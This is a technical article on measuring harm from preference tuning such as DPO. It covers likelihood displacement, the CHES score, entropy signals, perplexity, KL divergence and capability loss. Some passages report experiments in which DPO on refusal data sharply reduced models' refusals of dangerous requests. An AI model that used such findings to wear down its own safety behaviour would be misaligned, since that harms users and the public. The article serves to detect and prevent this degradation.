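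Ren and Sutherland looked for squeezing in real models by tuning several small Pythia and Qwen models and tracking many kinds of answer to 500 of the training requests, including rephrased versions of the preferred and rejected answers that the models never saw in training. During DPO, every kind of answer they tracked became less likely. They also recorded the probability of the model's top-ranked token at each position in the preferred answer. The total log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 in eight epochs, a larger rise than supervised fine-tuning produced for the preferred answers themselves (−130 to −90).

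Mouiche and Bahi (2026) measured a similar pattern in Pythia 410M in *Gradient-Gated DPO*. The log-probability of preferred answers fell by 11.90 and that of rejected answers by 26.35, while that of the top-ranked tokens rose by 5.85. The log-probability of unrelated answers fell by 27.55, more than that of the rejected ones.

Answers that were unlikely at the start can gain probability, although squeezing alone would move it to the likeliest one. In *3D-Properties*, Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025) built a toy model with four requests and ten possible answers, two of which never appeared in the preference data. Those two started at only about 2% each, compared with 12% for each of the others, but they gained probability late in training as both preferred and rejected answers declined.

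### Harmless and catastrophic displacement

Razin and colleagues call displacement benign when the answers that become more likely are about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic when they are much worse. To see which occurs, they tested a minimal case of preference tuning, in which a model read a statement and replied in one token whether it agreed. After supervised fine-tuning, they ran DPO on one statement with one pair of replies. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred reply's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different statements.

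| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of preferred reply | Replies that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 → 0.03 | other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama 3 8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 → 0.39 | "sure", "Maybe", "No", "Never" |
| OLMo 1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 → 0.01 | "No" after a space, "Yes" |
| Gemma 2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 → 0.44 | "no", "yes", "Yeah" |

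How far a preferred answer's probability falls is a poor guide to the harm. The largest fall, in Llama 3, was harmless because the probability moved from "Yes" to "yes", which means the same thing. The fall in Gemma was smaller, but it moved some probability to replies with the opposite meaning.

Training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" can make it more likely to say "Yes". A model stores a vector (a list of numbers) for each token, and a token's score depends on how well its vector matches the model's internal state. Training on a pair moves that state in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected one's. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first coordinate is agreement and the second is mildness. "No" is (−2, 0), "Never" is (−3, −1) and "Yes" is (2, 0). The difference between "No" and "Never" is (1, 1). A step in that direction changes the score of "Never" by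 −4, "No" by −2 and "Yes" by +2. The margin of "No" over "Never" grows by 2, but the score of "Yes" rises because the subtraction cancels most of what "No" and "Never" have in common and leaves a direction that points toward "Yes".

The same thing can happen with whole answers in safety training. Razin and colleagues took two chat models that already refused most dangerous requests and tried to make them refuse more. Each model wrote two answers to every request, a judge model labelled them, and refusals counted as better. For over 70% of requests both answers were refusals, so a separate reward model picked the preferred one. DPO then reduced refusals on the training requests from 80.5% to 54.8% in Gemma 2B and from 74.4% to 33.4% in Llama 3 8B. Refusals fell by similar amounts on requests kept out of training.

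This is strong evidence of damage because the data had no competing goal, such as helpfulness, that could explain the drop. It also shows a limit to the common advice to train on pairs the model wrote itself. Ren and Sutherland, and Yan and colleagues, expect such pairs to cause milder side effects because the rejected answers are then not so unlikely. Here the models wrote their own pairs, and the result was still catastrophic. But the setting was unusual because most pairs consisted of two refusals, so the result doesn't show how often ordinary preference data causes this kind of damage.

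### Finding risky pairs before training

The same analysis gives a way to find such pairs in advance. As a model reads an answer, it produces a hidden embedding at each position, a vector that represents the text so far. Let $H_w$ be the sum of these vectors over the preferred answer and $H_l$ the sum over the rejected one. Razin and colleagues define the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, score as

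$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l\rangle - \|H_w\|^2$$

This score has the same form as the entanglement formula for the preferred answer, but with the sign reversed and embeddings in place of gradients. Training on a pair with a high score is likely to lower the probability of that pair's preferred answer. Computing the score requires running the starting model over the dataset once, with no training.

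Razin and colleagues tested the score by using it to rank the pairs in a dataset, then running DPO separately on groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. Preferred answers lost more probability in groups with higher scores and gained probability in the lowest-scoring groups. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict displacement. In the safety data, pairs of two refusals or two compliant answers tended to score higher than mixed pairs. Training on only the lowest-scoring 5% of pairs prevented the drop in refusals. Keeping up to 15% also worked, but refusals fell with more than that.

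That is a lot of data to throw away, so a developer might prefer to read the highest-scoring pairs before deciding what to remove. The raw score tends to be higher when the rejected answer is the longer one, so Razin and colleagues filtered with a length-corrected version. Researchers have not settled on a fix. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) still calls displacement a critical issue and links it to pairs that are similar or ambiguous to the model.

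### Why displaced models often improve

Developers have used DPO successfully for years despite displacement, and Razin and colleagues infer from this that it is often harmless in general instruction-following. Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) found in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that some displacement can even help. They tuned models of 7 and 35 billion parameters with three preference losses and many settings. The best answers came from models that gave the preferred answers a moderate probability, not the highest. Models that gave them slightly lower probabilities wrote more varied answers and did better on new requests, while models that gave them higher probabilities were better at recalling facts. A developer of a factual question-answering system should therefore tolerate less displacement than a developer of a writing assistant.

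A large fall in an answer's total log-probability can also come from a few tokens. In *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026) compared token probabilities in Llama 3.1 8B before and after DPO. Most log-probabilities rose or fell by less than 2.5, but the token that fell most in an answer typically fell by about 10. That drop alone makes the whole answer about 22,000 times less likely, even if the model predicts every other token as well as before. Im and colleagues argue that this is why models can write better answers while the preferred ones become less likely.

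Their own results suggest caution, though. After DPO, the Llama model's length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 rose from 18.8% to 21.7%, but its average score on seven tests of knowledge and common sense fell by 3.25 points. A version of DPO that reduced displacement raised the win rate to 25.0% and the average score by 3.04 points. That version also divided log-probabilities by length, so displacement may not explain all of the difference. Still, the model's improvement at chat did not show that displacement was harmless.

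### How to check a run

The first step is to set aside some preference pairs before training and record the log-probability of each preferred answer at regular intervals during training. Dividing by the answer's length in tokens makes the numbers easier to interpret. A fall of 60 in a 200-token answer is 0.3 per token, which makes each token about a quarter less likely on average. In a 20-token answer, the same fall is 3 per token, which makes each token about 20 times less likely on average. Recording the largest fall in any single token also helps show whether the fall is spread across the answer or concentrated in a few tokens.

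An early fall in the probability of preferred answers deserves attention because it may not reverse. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) tuned Llama 3 8B with DPO for four epochs on summaries of forum posts. Of the preferred answers that became less likely in the first epoch, 99.63% became less likely again in each of the next three.

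The next step is to find out which answers became more likely. A developer can start with a quick test based on Ren and Sutherland's method. For some of the held-out requests, the developer writes a rephrased version of the preferred answer, an answer with the opposite meaning and an answer to a different question, then scores them all under the starting and tuned models. The displacement is probably harmless if the preferred answer became less likely but its rephrasing became more likely, and probably harmful if the opposite answer became more likely. This test only covers answers someone thought to write, so the developer also needs to sample new answers from both models and compare them. For safety data, that means checking whether refusals have turned into compliance.

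### Entropy and probability mass

Shi and colleagues propose two further signals, which need only the model's probabilities for its ten likeliest next tokens. One is their entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability among them:

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{10} p_i \log_2 p_i$$

If the ten probabilities are rescaled to add up to one, $H$ ranges from 0, when one token has all the probability, to 3.32, when all ten are equally likely. It is 0.72 when one token has 91% and the other nine have 1% each, and 2.42 when one has 55% and the other nine have 5% each. The other signal is probability mass, which is the ten tokens' total probability before rescaling. If it drops from 99% to 80%, the model will pick a token from outside the top ten at one step in five, unless the sampling settings exclude unlikely tokens.

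In Shi and colleagues' runs with DPO and IPO, entropy rose at first as the preferred answers became less likely, and the quality of the answers improved. Later entropy began to fall, and quality often began to fall at about the same time. The researchers suggest that other tokens had by then become more likely than those of the preferred answers and were taking probability from them. In runs with a third loss, called hinge loss, entropy kept rising, but the total probability of the ten most likely tokens fell, and the answers became more random and worse. A developer therefore needs to track both measures, because tracking entropy alone would not have revealed the failure with hinge loss.

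The evidence for these signals is promising but limited. The turning points come from training curves, and Shi and colleagues give no threshold or false-alarm rate. They measured quality with a proprietary reward model instead of human judges. How widely a model should spread its probability also depends on the request. A good model asked for a random number from 0 to 10, for example, should spread it widely. It makes more sense to look for a change of direction within a run, on a fixed set of requests, than to compare one model's entropy with another's.

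### What users might notice

The two kinds of failure tend to look different in the answers. A model is more likely to repeat phrases when probability is concentrated on a few tokens, and Ren and Sutherland link this repetition to squeezing. When probability is spread over too many tokens, the model may switch to another language partway through an answer.

Preference tuning is especially likely to disrupt how answers end. Every complete answer finishes with the same special token, so the loss raises that token's probability in the preferred answer and lowers it in the rejected one. The model may carry on and repeat itself if the token becomes too unlikely where an answer should end, or stop abruptly if it becomes too likely elsewhere. A cap on answer length can also cut answers short, which can be ruled out by checking whether the model produced the end token itself. If it did, leaving that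 token out of the loss would remove the conflicting updates.

### Adding a likelihood term

The most common remedy adds a second term to the loss that rewards the model for keeping preferred answers likely:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)\big]$$

The number $\lambda$ sets the term's strength. Meta used such a term for Llama 3.1 in 2024, and Nvidia used one for Nemotron. According to Shi and colleagues, the aim was to preserve formatting and keep the log-probability of the preferred answers from dropping.

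In the entanglement formulas, the term strengthens the push on the preferred answer. In the second row of the gradient table, where both answers fell, a push 1.5 times as strong would raise the preferred answer by 1 (1.5 × 4 − 5) and lower the rejected one by 1.5 (1.5 × 5 − 9). A push twice as strong as the original would raise both, by 3 and 1 respectively. The right strength therefore depends on the data and the model.

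The term's effect varied widely across experiments. In Razin and colleagues' safety test, it prevented the fall in refusals, although filtering the data raised refusals more. When Im and colleagues added it to DPO on Mistral 7B, the model's average score on general tests rose by 3.88 points, whereas plain DPO lowered it by 2.80. With Llama 3.1 8B, the same method cut the win rate against GPT-4 from 25.1% to 4.1%, while the average test score rose slightly. Someone who tracked only the preferred answers' log-probability, or only the test scores, could have missed that drop in win rate. Shi and colleagues found that the term can push likelihood too high, which makes answers worse again.

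### Losses that resist displacement

N-DPO, the version of DPO that did better in Im and colleagues' tests, is a 2026 method designed to prevent displacement without simply raising the probability of preferred answers. It penalizes any change in the combined length-adjusted probability of the two answers, so that any probability the rejected answer loses goes mainly to the preferred one.

Mouiche and Bahi weaken the push on a rejected answer once it is already very unlikely, which is where squeezing is worst. In Pythia 410M, the preferred answers rose by 1.17 with this change, where they had fallen by 11.90 without it, and unrelated answers fell by only 1.42. The margin grew by 8.48 instead of 14.45. Mouiche and Bahi also tested an earlier remedy from Ren and Sutherland, which first trains the model on both answers so that the rejected one starts out more likely. When Ren and Sutherland tested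 it, ChatGPT preferred the resulting model's answers to those from ordinary DPO in up to 69% of comparisons. When Mouiche and Bahi tested it, the preferred answers still fell by 12.2. Both results can hold, because Ren and Sutherland measured the quality of new answers, while Mouiche and Bahi measured the probability of existing ones.

Pipano and colleagues change the implicit reward itself. Their loss, SquaredPO, divides β by the ratio of an answer's current probability to its starting probability. If a preferred answer falls to a tenth of its starting probability, its effective β becomes ten times as large, and the fall lowers its implicit reward ten times as much as in DPO. They prove that SquaredPO has a property necessary for ruling out displacement and that DPO lacks it. They have not proved that the property is sufficient, and in their experiments preferred answers still became less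 likely under SquaredPO, though by much less than under DPO.

SquaredPO's benefit appeared only with longer training. After one, two and four epochs, DPO's win rate against the starting model was 51.8%, 45.0% and 34.7%, while SquaredPO's stayed between 50.6% and 51.0%. After one epoch, the two also scored almost the same on standard chat tests, with DPO slightly ahead. SquaredPO prevented the later decline, but its win rate near 50% means its summaries were barely better than the starting model's. Stopping DPO after one epoch would have worked about as well.

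## Perplexity and distance from the starting model

The checks so far rely mostly on the training log and the preference pairs. With a little more computing, a developer can run the starting and tuned models on other text and compare how well each predicts it, or measure how much their predictions differ. Neither check requires grading answers. The results show how much tuning changed the model and roughly where, but they are weak evidence about whether the model got worse.

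### Three measurements called perplexity

Developers use the word "perplexity" for at least three different checks on a tuned model.

| Measurement | Which model predicts the text | Which text |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary-text perplexity | The tuned model | Articles, fiction, code and other text kept out of training |
| Good-answer perplexity | The tuned model | Answers that people have already checked |
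| Output perplexity | The starting model | Answers the tuned model has just written |

The baseline for ordinary-text and good-answer perplexity is the starting model's perplexity on the same text. The baseline for output perplexity is the starting model's perplexity on its own answers to the same requests, sampled with the same settings.

Perplexity on ordinary text can rise because the model has lost knowledge, or because it now gives more probability to text that looks like a chat answer. A model that has learned to stop after two paragraphs will give a third a lower probability, even if it has lost none of the knowledge in it. A fall in perplexity may only mean that the text resembles the preferred answers, as an encyclopedia entry might. It therefore helps to measure perplexity separately on several kinds of text. If it falls on explanatory articles and rises on fiction and code, the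 model has probably shifted toward one style of writing.

Good-answer perplexity is closer to what users care about, but it can rise when only the model's wording has changed, because each checked answer is just one of many good wordings. Suppose tuning teaches a model to reply "Paris." where it used to write "The capital of France is Paris." If the probability of opening with "The" drops from 50% to 2%, that drop raises the perplexity of the longer answer, even though the model still names the right capital. An evaluator can avoid this by supplying the words "The capital of France is" and scoring only the next word. Good-answer perplexity can also fall without the model's answers becoming more accurate. If the same author or model wrote both the checked answers and the preferred answers used in training, the tuned model may only have picked up that author's style.

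Output perplexity rises when the tuned model writes text that is less likely under the starting model. Gibberish and sudden changes of language raise it, but so does a correct solution that the starting model would rarely produce. It falls when the answers become more predictable to the starting model, which may be because they are clearer, blander or more repetitive.

### Why repetitive text scores well

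A language model can easily predict a third copy of a sentence that has already appeared twice, so a broken answer that repeats itself can get a better (lower) perplexity than a sensible one. Suppose the starting model's average loss, or negative log-probability, on a ten-token sentence is 3 nats per token the first time, 1 the second time and 0.1 in each of eight further copies. (Nats are the units for natural logarithms, and a token with a probability of 5% has a loss of about 3 nats.) The average over all 100 tokens is 0.48 nats, which gives a perplexity of 1.6. A sensible paragraph with an average loss of 2 nats per token has a perplexity of 7.4.

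More generally, the most probable text is often not the best text. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2019 experiment by Holtzman and colleagues in which generating text with some randomness produced less probable but better writing than searching for the most probable text.

Low output perplexity therefore doesn't show on its own that a model is undamaged. A simple count of repeated phrases catches the worst cases, and the answers with the lowest and highest output perplexity are good ones to read first.

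### What an average hides

Suppose the starting model's log-probability on held-out text averaged −2.0 per token and the tuned model's averages −2.2. Perplexity has risen from 7.4 to 9.0. Two very different changes could produce this rise.

If every token loses 0.2 nats of log-probability, each becomes about 18% less likely. The same words would mostly remain the most likely, and users might notice nothing. The average loss is also 0.2 nats if 95% of tokens are unchanged and the other 5%, or 20 tokens in a 400-token passage, lose 4 nats each, which makes them about 55 times less likely. The model has probably lost something users need if those tokens are dates, doses and minus signs, but the change is harmless if they are the symbols that mark headings and tuning discouraged headings.

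Losses can even leave the average unchanged. If 95% of tokens gain 0.2 nats and 5% lose 3.8, the two cancel exactly.

The software already has to calculate every token's log-probability, so saving these values and subtracting one model's from the other's takes almost no extra work. The median change would be −0.2 in the case where every token became slightly less likely and zero in the case where a few became much less likely. Sorting the tokens by how much log-probability they lost and reading the worst 50 in context usually shows what kind of change it is. In the DPO run on Llama 3.1 8B described earlier, only a few tokens had large drops.

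An error bar for the average should come from resampling whole documents. Neighboring tokens tend to be similarly easy or hard to predict, so treating each token as an independent observation makes the result look more certain than it is.

### Perplexity and accuracy

In *EvoLM*, Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) trained more than 100 models of up to 4 billion parameters from scratch, varying the amounts of pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Among the models that had gone through the later stages, validation perplexity had almost no correlation with accuracy on problems involving mathematics, code, logic, tables and common sense.

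Scoring the models' own answers worked much better. Qi and colleagues had each model write 16 answers per problem and used a separate reward model to grade them. On most of the tasks, the correlation between average grade and accuracy was between about 0.62 and 0.84. The exception was a test of common sense, where it was low.

None of these models was trained on preference pairs, and their reinforcement learning used problems with checkable answers. The study also compared finished models with one another, while a check for damage compares a model with its own starting point. A jump in ordinary-text perplexity from 7 to 70 after tuning would still be a good reason to look for a fault. The result does show that small differences in perplexity are a poor way to choose among working models.

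Veličković and colleagues prove that a model can make an error with almost no effect on perplexity. Their theorem concerns a model that must copy a string of zeros and ones. Suppose the model can copy every prefix of some infinite string, giving each correct digit a probability of at least $1-\gamma$. Then at every sufficiently large length there is another string that the model copies wrongly, even though that string's log-perplexity is at most slightly above $-\log(1-\gamma)$.

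The proof starts from a known property of transformers, the design behind nearly all language models. If two long inputs differ in only a tiny share of their positions and end in the same symbol, the model gives almost the same predictions for both. So if one digit in a long string is changed, the model will copy the old digit instead of the new one. Perplexity averages the penalty for that one mistake over the whole string. If the string has 1,000 digits and the model is 99% confident in each digit it copies, perplexity is 1.010 on the original string and about 1.015 on the changed one.

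The theorem assumes a common family of methods for encoding word order, and a model that always picks the most likely next token. With random sampling, a similar result holds if the model is confident enough to get through the whole string without an error. The theorem proves that such failures exist, but not how common they are. Veličković and colleagues tried long strings on Gemma 3 4B, a general-purpose model from Google, and saw the predicted trend, with a lot of noise. For someone checking a tuned model, the practical risk is that one wrong digit in a long calculation would barely change the perplexity.

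### Confidence changes perplexity too

Perplexity also depends on how sure a model is, not only on how often it is right. Veličković and colleagues show this with a model that answers yes-or-no questions and is always equally confident. If it is right a share $a$ of the time and gives its chosen answer a probability of $1-\gamma$, then

$$\log(\text{perplexity}) = -a\log(1-\gamma) - (1-a)\log\gamma$$

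If preference tuning makes a model more confident, its perplexity can rise even as its accuracy improves. A model with 80% accuracy and a constant 80% confidence has a perplexity of 1.65. A model with 85% accuracy and a constant 99% confidence has a higher perplexity, 2.01, because perplexity heavily penalizes confident mistakes. Too little confidence also raises perplexity. A model with 80% accuracy and 60% confidence has a perplexity of 1.81, while a less accurate one, with 75% accuracy and 75% confidence, has 1.75.

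They also tracked a small model as it learned to tell whether a string contains an odd number of ones, saving a copy every 100 steps. On strings of up to 16 digits, the lengths used in training, lower perplexity went with better scores (correlation −0.94). On strings of 128 digits, the correlation turned positive, and the copy with the best score had one of the worst perplexities. Perplexity is therefore more reliable on text like the training data than on unfamiliar kinds of problem.

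### A figure from before tuning cannot show what tuning did

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) for perplexity as a measure that AI companies could share. Pachocki reasons that most of a model's ability comes from learning to predict a very large body of text, so better prediction is what to track. Anthropic's chief science officer replied in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan calls pretraining loss, the logarithm of perplexity, an excellent research tool, but points out that it does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows.

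Training after pretraining can add a lot of capability. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which have roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Lorica attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning.

Companies measure pretraining loss before reinforcement learning begins, so it could not have reflected the gain. The example doesn't show how the finished models' perplexities compared. In preference tuning, too, a perplexity figure recorded for the starting model can't reflect what tuning later added or removed.

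The exchange also raised a problem with comparing perplexity across different models. Davidmanheim (2026) explains in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. If a model gives a word a probability of 1/16 as a single token, its perplexity on that word is 16. If another model splits the word into two tokens and gives each a probability of 1/4, the word is just as likely, but the perplexity per token is 4. A starting model and its tuned version normally split text the same way, so the problem mostly arises when comparing a tuned model with a rival. Dividing the total log-probability by the number of characters instead of tokens removes the problem.

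### Estimating KL divergence from samples

The exact formula for KL divergence adds up terms for every possible answer, which is out of reach for real models, so developers estimate it from samples. They have the tuned model write an answer $y_i$ to each of $n$ requests, score every answer under both models, and average the difference:

$$\hat D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x_i) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x_i)\big]$$

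The second term contains the same information as output perplexity. KL divergence also depends on how sure the tuned model was of its own answers, and this can reverse the conclusion. In the earlier example, tuning raised the probability of "blue" from 60% to 90%. The starting model's output perplexity fell from 1.96 on its own words to 1.74 on the tuned model's, because the tuned model more often wrote the word that both models favored. From output perplexity alone, one might conclude that the tuned model had stayed close to the starting model, but the KL divergence is 0.23.

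Small samples give unreliable estimates. In this example, each "blue" contributes +0.41 and each "green" −1.39. A ten-word sample with one "green" gives the right answer, 0.23, but one with three gives −0.13, even though the true KL divergence can't be negative. About 7% of ten-word samples would contain three or more and give a negative estimate.

It is better to use the models' full predictions. At every position in a sampled answer, both models give a probability to every token in the vocabulary, so the software can calculate the exact divergence at that position and then add up the positions:

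$$\hat D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t}\sum_{v}\pi_\theta(v \mid x_i, y_{i,<t})\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(v \mid x_i, y_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(v \mid x_i, y_{i,<t})}$$

Here $v$ runs over the vocabulary. In the example with "blue" and "green", this gives 0.23 from a single sample. For longer answers, the result is still somewhat noisy because it depends on which answers the model happened to write. The method also needs more memory. If that is a problem, the software can compute $r - 1 - \log r$ from only the sampled token's probabilities, where $r$ is the starting model's probability divided by the tuned model's. This estimate has the right average and is never negative, although a few tokens with a very large $r$ can dominate it.

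Chat software commonly makes a model favor its most likely tokens or excludes unlikely ones. These settings often distort the result because the sampled answers don't follow the probabilities in the formula, so the developer should switch them off for this measurement. The total divergence also grows with answer length. At 0.01 per token, it is 1 over 100 tokens and 10 over 1,000, so a model that only started to write longer answers would seem to have moved further. Reporting the divergence per token as well as per answer helps show the effect of length.

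### Which model should write the answers

The formulas above take the average over answers from the tuned model. A developer can also swap the models' roles and average over answers from the starting model. The two versions are sensitive to different changes.

Suppose the starting model writes rhyming verse for 10% of requests for a poem and free verse for the rest, and tuning cuts the share of rhyming verse to 0.01%. Counting only the choice between the two forms, the KL divergence averaged over the tuned model's answers is 0.10. Even if rhyme vanished, it would rise only to 0.11, because the tuned model's answers would include no rhyming verse to count. Averaged over the starting model's answers, the divergence is 0.60, and it would keep growing as rhyme became rarer. If tuning had instead raised the share of rhyming verse from 0.01% to 10%, the two figures would swap.

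Averaging over the starting model's answers is therefore the better way to look for things the model has stopped doing. It also takes less computation, since the developer can generate those answers once and reuse them for every checkpoint. Averaging over the tuned model's answers is better for finding new behavior, such as gibberish. The penalty in RLHF uses this version, so RLHF logs usually include an estimate of it. Researchers also set limits on it to control how hard they pursue a reward.

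The meaning of a large divergence depends on the requests used to measure it. It may only show that training worked if the requests are like those in the preference data, but it is harder to explain as an intended change on requests the data never covered, such as arithmetic or questions in another language. Averaging the two groups would hide this difference, so it makes sense to measure them separately.

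### Does distance predict forgetting?

If a model's distance from its starting point reliably predicted lost abilities, a developer could skip many slower tests. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) argues that KL divergence, measured over the starting model's answers to requests from the new task only, predicts how much the model forgets about other tasks.

They first tested the rule on a small image classifier that could tell odd handwritten digits from even ones and recognize clothing. They trained it further on digits alone, using supervised training or reinforcement learning with many settings, then measured how much accuracy it lost on clothing. A curve based on KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, or 93% when the divergence was averaged over the tuned model's answers. Measures of how far the model's weights had moved accounted for only 34% to 58%.

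The researchers also worked out which labels would teach the digit task perfectly while moving the classifier as little as possible. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because they deliberately changed the distance and the forgetting changed with it.

The link between KL divergence and forgetting was weaker in language models. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and using software tools, then tested it on six general benchmarks. KL divergence accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting. They attribute the weaker fit to noise in their estimates of KL divergence and accuracy. They compared KL divergence with weight changes, and its two versions with each other, only in the image classifier.

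Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, found a weaker relationship. They trained Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on one task at a time and measured the average drop in accuracy on others. Across all their models, methods and tasks, the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting was 0.52. A straight line with that correlation accounts for about 27% of the variation. (The figure of 71% comes from a curve, which can follow the data more closely, so the two are not strictly comparable.)

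Some of their results show why a single threshold for KL divergence would not work. MMLU is the general knowledge exam mentioned earlier, and Countdown is an arithmetic puzzle.

| Model and training task | Training method | KL divergence | Average drop on other tasks (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, MMLU | Supervised, on its own correct answers | 3.0 | 14.0 |
| Qwen 1.5B, MMLU | Supervised, on a larger model's answers | 9.2 | 11.9 |
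| Qwen 1.5B, MMLU | Reinforcement learning | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Llama 1B, Countdown | Supervised, on its own correct answers | 796.7 | 25.3 |
| Llama 1B, Countdown | Supervised, on a larger model's answers | 1,254.7 | 24.2 |
| Llama 1B, Countdown | Reinforcement learning | 70.6 | −0.6 |

The Llama model trained by reinforcement learning had a KL divergence of 70.6 and lost nothing on other tasks, while the Qwen model trained on its own answers lost 14 points with a divergence of only 3.0. Differences in answer length may explain part of the difference in divergence, since divergence adds up over tokens.

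The rule also fails in some comparisons on the same task. Reinforcement learning always gave the smallest divergence and the smallest drop, as Shenfeld and colleagues would predict. But Chen and colleagues report six comparisons between the two kinds of supervised training, and in four of them the model that moved further from its starting point forgot less. Much of the overall correlation may therefore reflect the difference between reinforcement learning and supervised training. A developer comparing several runs of the same method has less reason to expect KL divergence to identify the one that forgot most.

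Neither study provides much evidence about preference tuning. Chen and colleagues used supervised training and reinforcement learning with checkable answers. Shenfeld and colleagues came closest in one experiment, where they used SimPO, a relative of DPO, to train a model on pairs of correct and incorrect answers to science questions. At similar accuracy, SimPO moved the model further than reinforcement learning did and caused more forgetting, much like supervised training. They conclude that the difference comes from whether a model learns from its own current answers, as in reinforcement learning, or from answers written elsewhere, as in their SimPO run. This suggests that DPO on a fixed dataset carries more risk of forgetting than RLHF, but the evidence is one experiment on one small model, and the answer pairs reflected correctness rather than human preference.

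A small KL penalty does not reliably protect against forgetting either. When Chen and colleagues removed the penalty from reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, the models forgot no more than before in most cases. Removing it could well do more harm when the reward comes from a learned model.

For now, KL divergence is more useful for choosing tests than for replacing them. A developer can measure it separately on arithmetic, code, translation and other kinds of request, and compare each figure with those from earlier successful tuning runs on the same starting model. If the divergence on arithmetic is five times its usual level and the preference data contained no arithmetic, arithmetic is the first ability to test.

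## Testing whether abilities have been lost

To find out whether a model has lost an ability through tuning, a developer can give the starting and tuned models the same questions and compare their scores. This takes more work than running the models over fixed text, because both have to write answers and a person or program has to mark them. A lower score may be due to chance or to the marking, and the score may stay the same even though the tuned model gets many questions wrong that the starting model got right.

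### The alignment tax, from InstructGPT to SimPO

The alignment tax became widely known through OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 tuned with RLHF. People preferred its answers, but it did worse than GPT-3 on some public tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Mixing pretraining text into the reinforcement learning greatly reduced these drops in performance.

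School mathematics later became a common example. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) compared its method with eight other preference-learning methods. The table gives accuracy on the GSM8K school mathematics problems for two of the paper's four set-ups.

| | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 28.1% | 68.7% |
| DPO | 21.8% | 49.8% |
| SimPO | 22.2% | 50.7% |
| KTO | 38.5% | 57.0% |
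| ORPO | 42.2% | 64.6% |
| RRHF | 4.8% | 66.1% |

DPO lowered the Llama model's mathematics score by 19 points but hardly changed its general knowledge, as measured by MMLU (67.1% to 66.9%). The model's length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 Turbo in chat rose from 26.0% to 40.3%, so a developer who tested only chat and knowledge would have judged the tuning a clear success.

Users of the published Llama models then reported losses of this kind, and Meng and colleagues repeated the SimPO training at three learning rates. The highest learning rate gave a win rate of 53.7%, but the mathematics score fell from 78.5% to 57.4%. At half that learning rate, the win rate was 44.6% and the mathematics score was 77.0%, so the model kept about two-thirds of the improvement in chat and lost 1.5 points in mathematics. On Gemma 2 9B, none of the three learning rates they tried reduced the mathematics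 score.

Later results make the pattern harder to explain. Qu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *LSC-DPO*, started from the same Llama 3 8B base model as one of the SimPO set-ups and trained on the same two datasets. DPO raised the model's GSM8K score from 49.2% to 55.0%, whereas Meng and colleagues had seen it fall from 46.3% to 38.7%. ORPO lowered the score in the newer study and raised it in the older one. Qu and colleagues report that the published SimPO checkpoints gave very similar results to their own under the same evaluation. Part of the original drop may therefore have come from how Meng and colleagues ran the test, but Qu and colleagues do not print the scores. Neither study establishes a general effect of DPO on mathematics, so a developer has to measure it for each model.

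### A broader test

Thede and colleagues built CapTrack to measure forgetting in the broad sense described earlier. It draws about 19,300 items from 28 existing benchmarks. They trained seven models, with 4 to 80 billion parameters, on legal or medical data and used CapTrack to test them.

DPO did much less harm than supervised instruction tuning. The average score fell by 12.66% after instruction tuning and by 2.43% after DPO, or 2.71% when the researchers matched the training conditions. These are percentages of the starting score, so a fall from 60 to 54 counts as 10%.

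On the legal data, DPO still reduced performance across languages by about 9% and the Llama models' refusals of unsafe requests by 7.1%. But when it followed instruction tuning, it also repaired some of the damage. Instruction tuning had cut the share of relevant information in the Llama models' answers by 14.1%, and DPO raised it to 4.8% above the starting level.

The averages should be read with some care because CapTrack counts shorter answers and less formatting as losses. Instruction tuning shortened the Llama models' answers by about a third, which some users would welcome. The researchers also used a single training configuration, and the SimPO results show how much the learning rate alone can matter. Preference tuning does not always cause less forgetting than supervised training. In the experiment described in the previous section, Shenfeld and colleagues trained a small model on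 answer pairs, and this caused about as much forgetting as supervised training did.

### How an unchanged score can hide lost answers

If ten of a model's answers change from right to wrong and ten others change from wrong to right, its score stays the same. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) call each of these changes a flip. They studied compressed models, which store their weights less precisely or leave some out to save memory. Six methods of storing weights less precisely changed accuracy by 2% or less but flipped up to 13.6% of answers.

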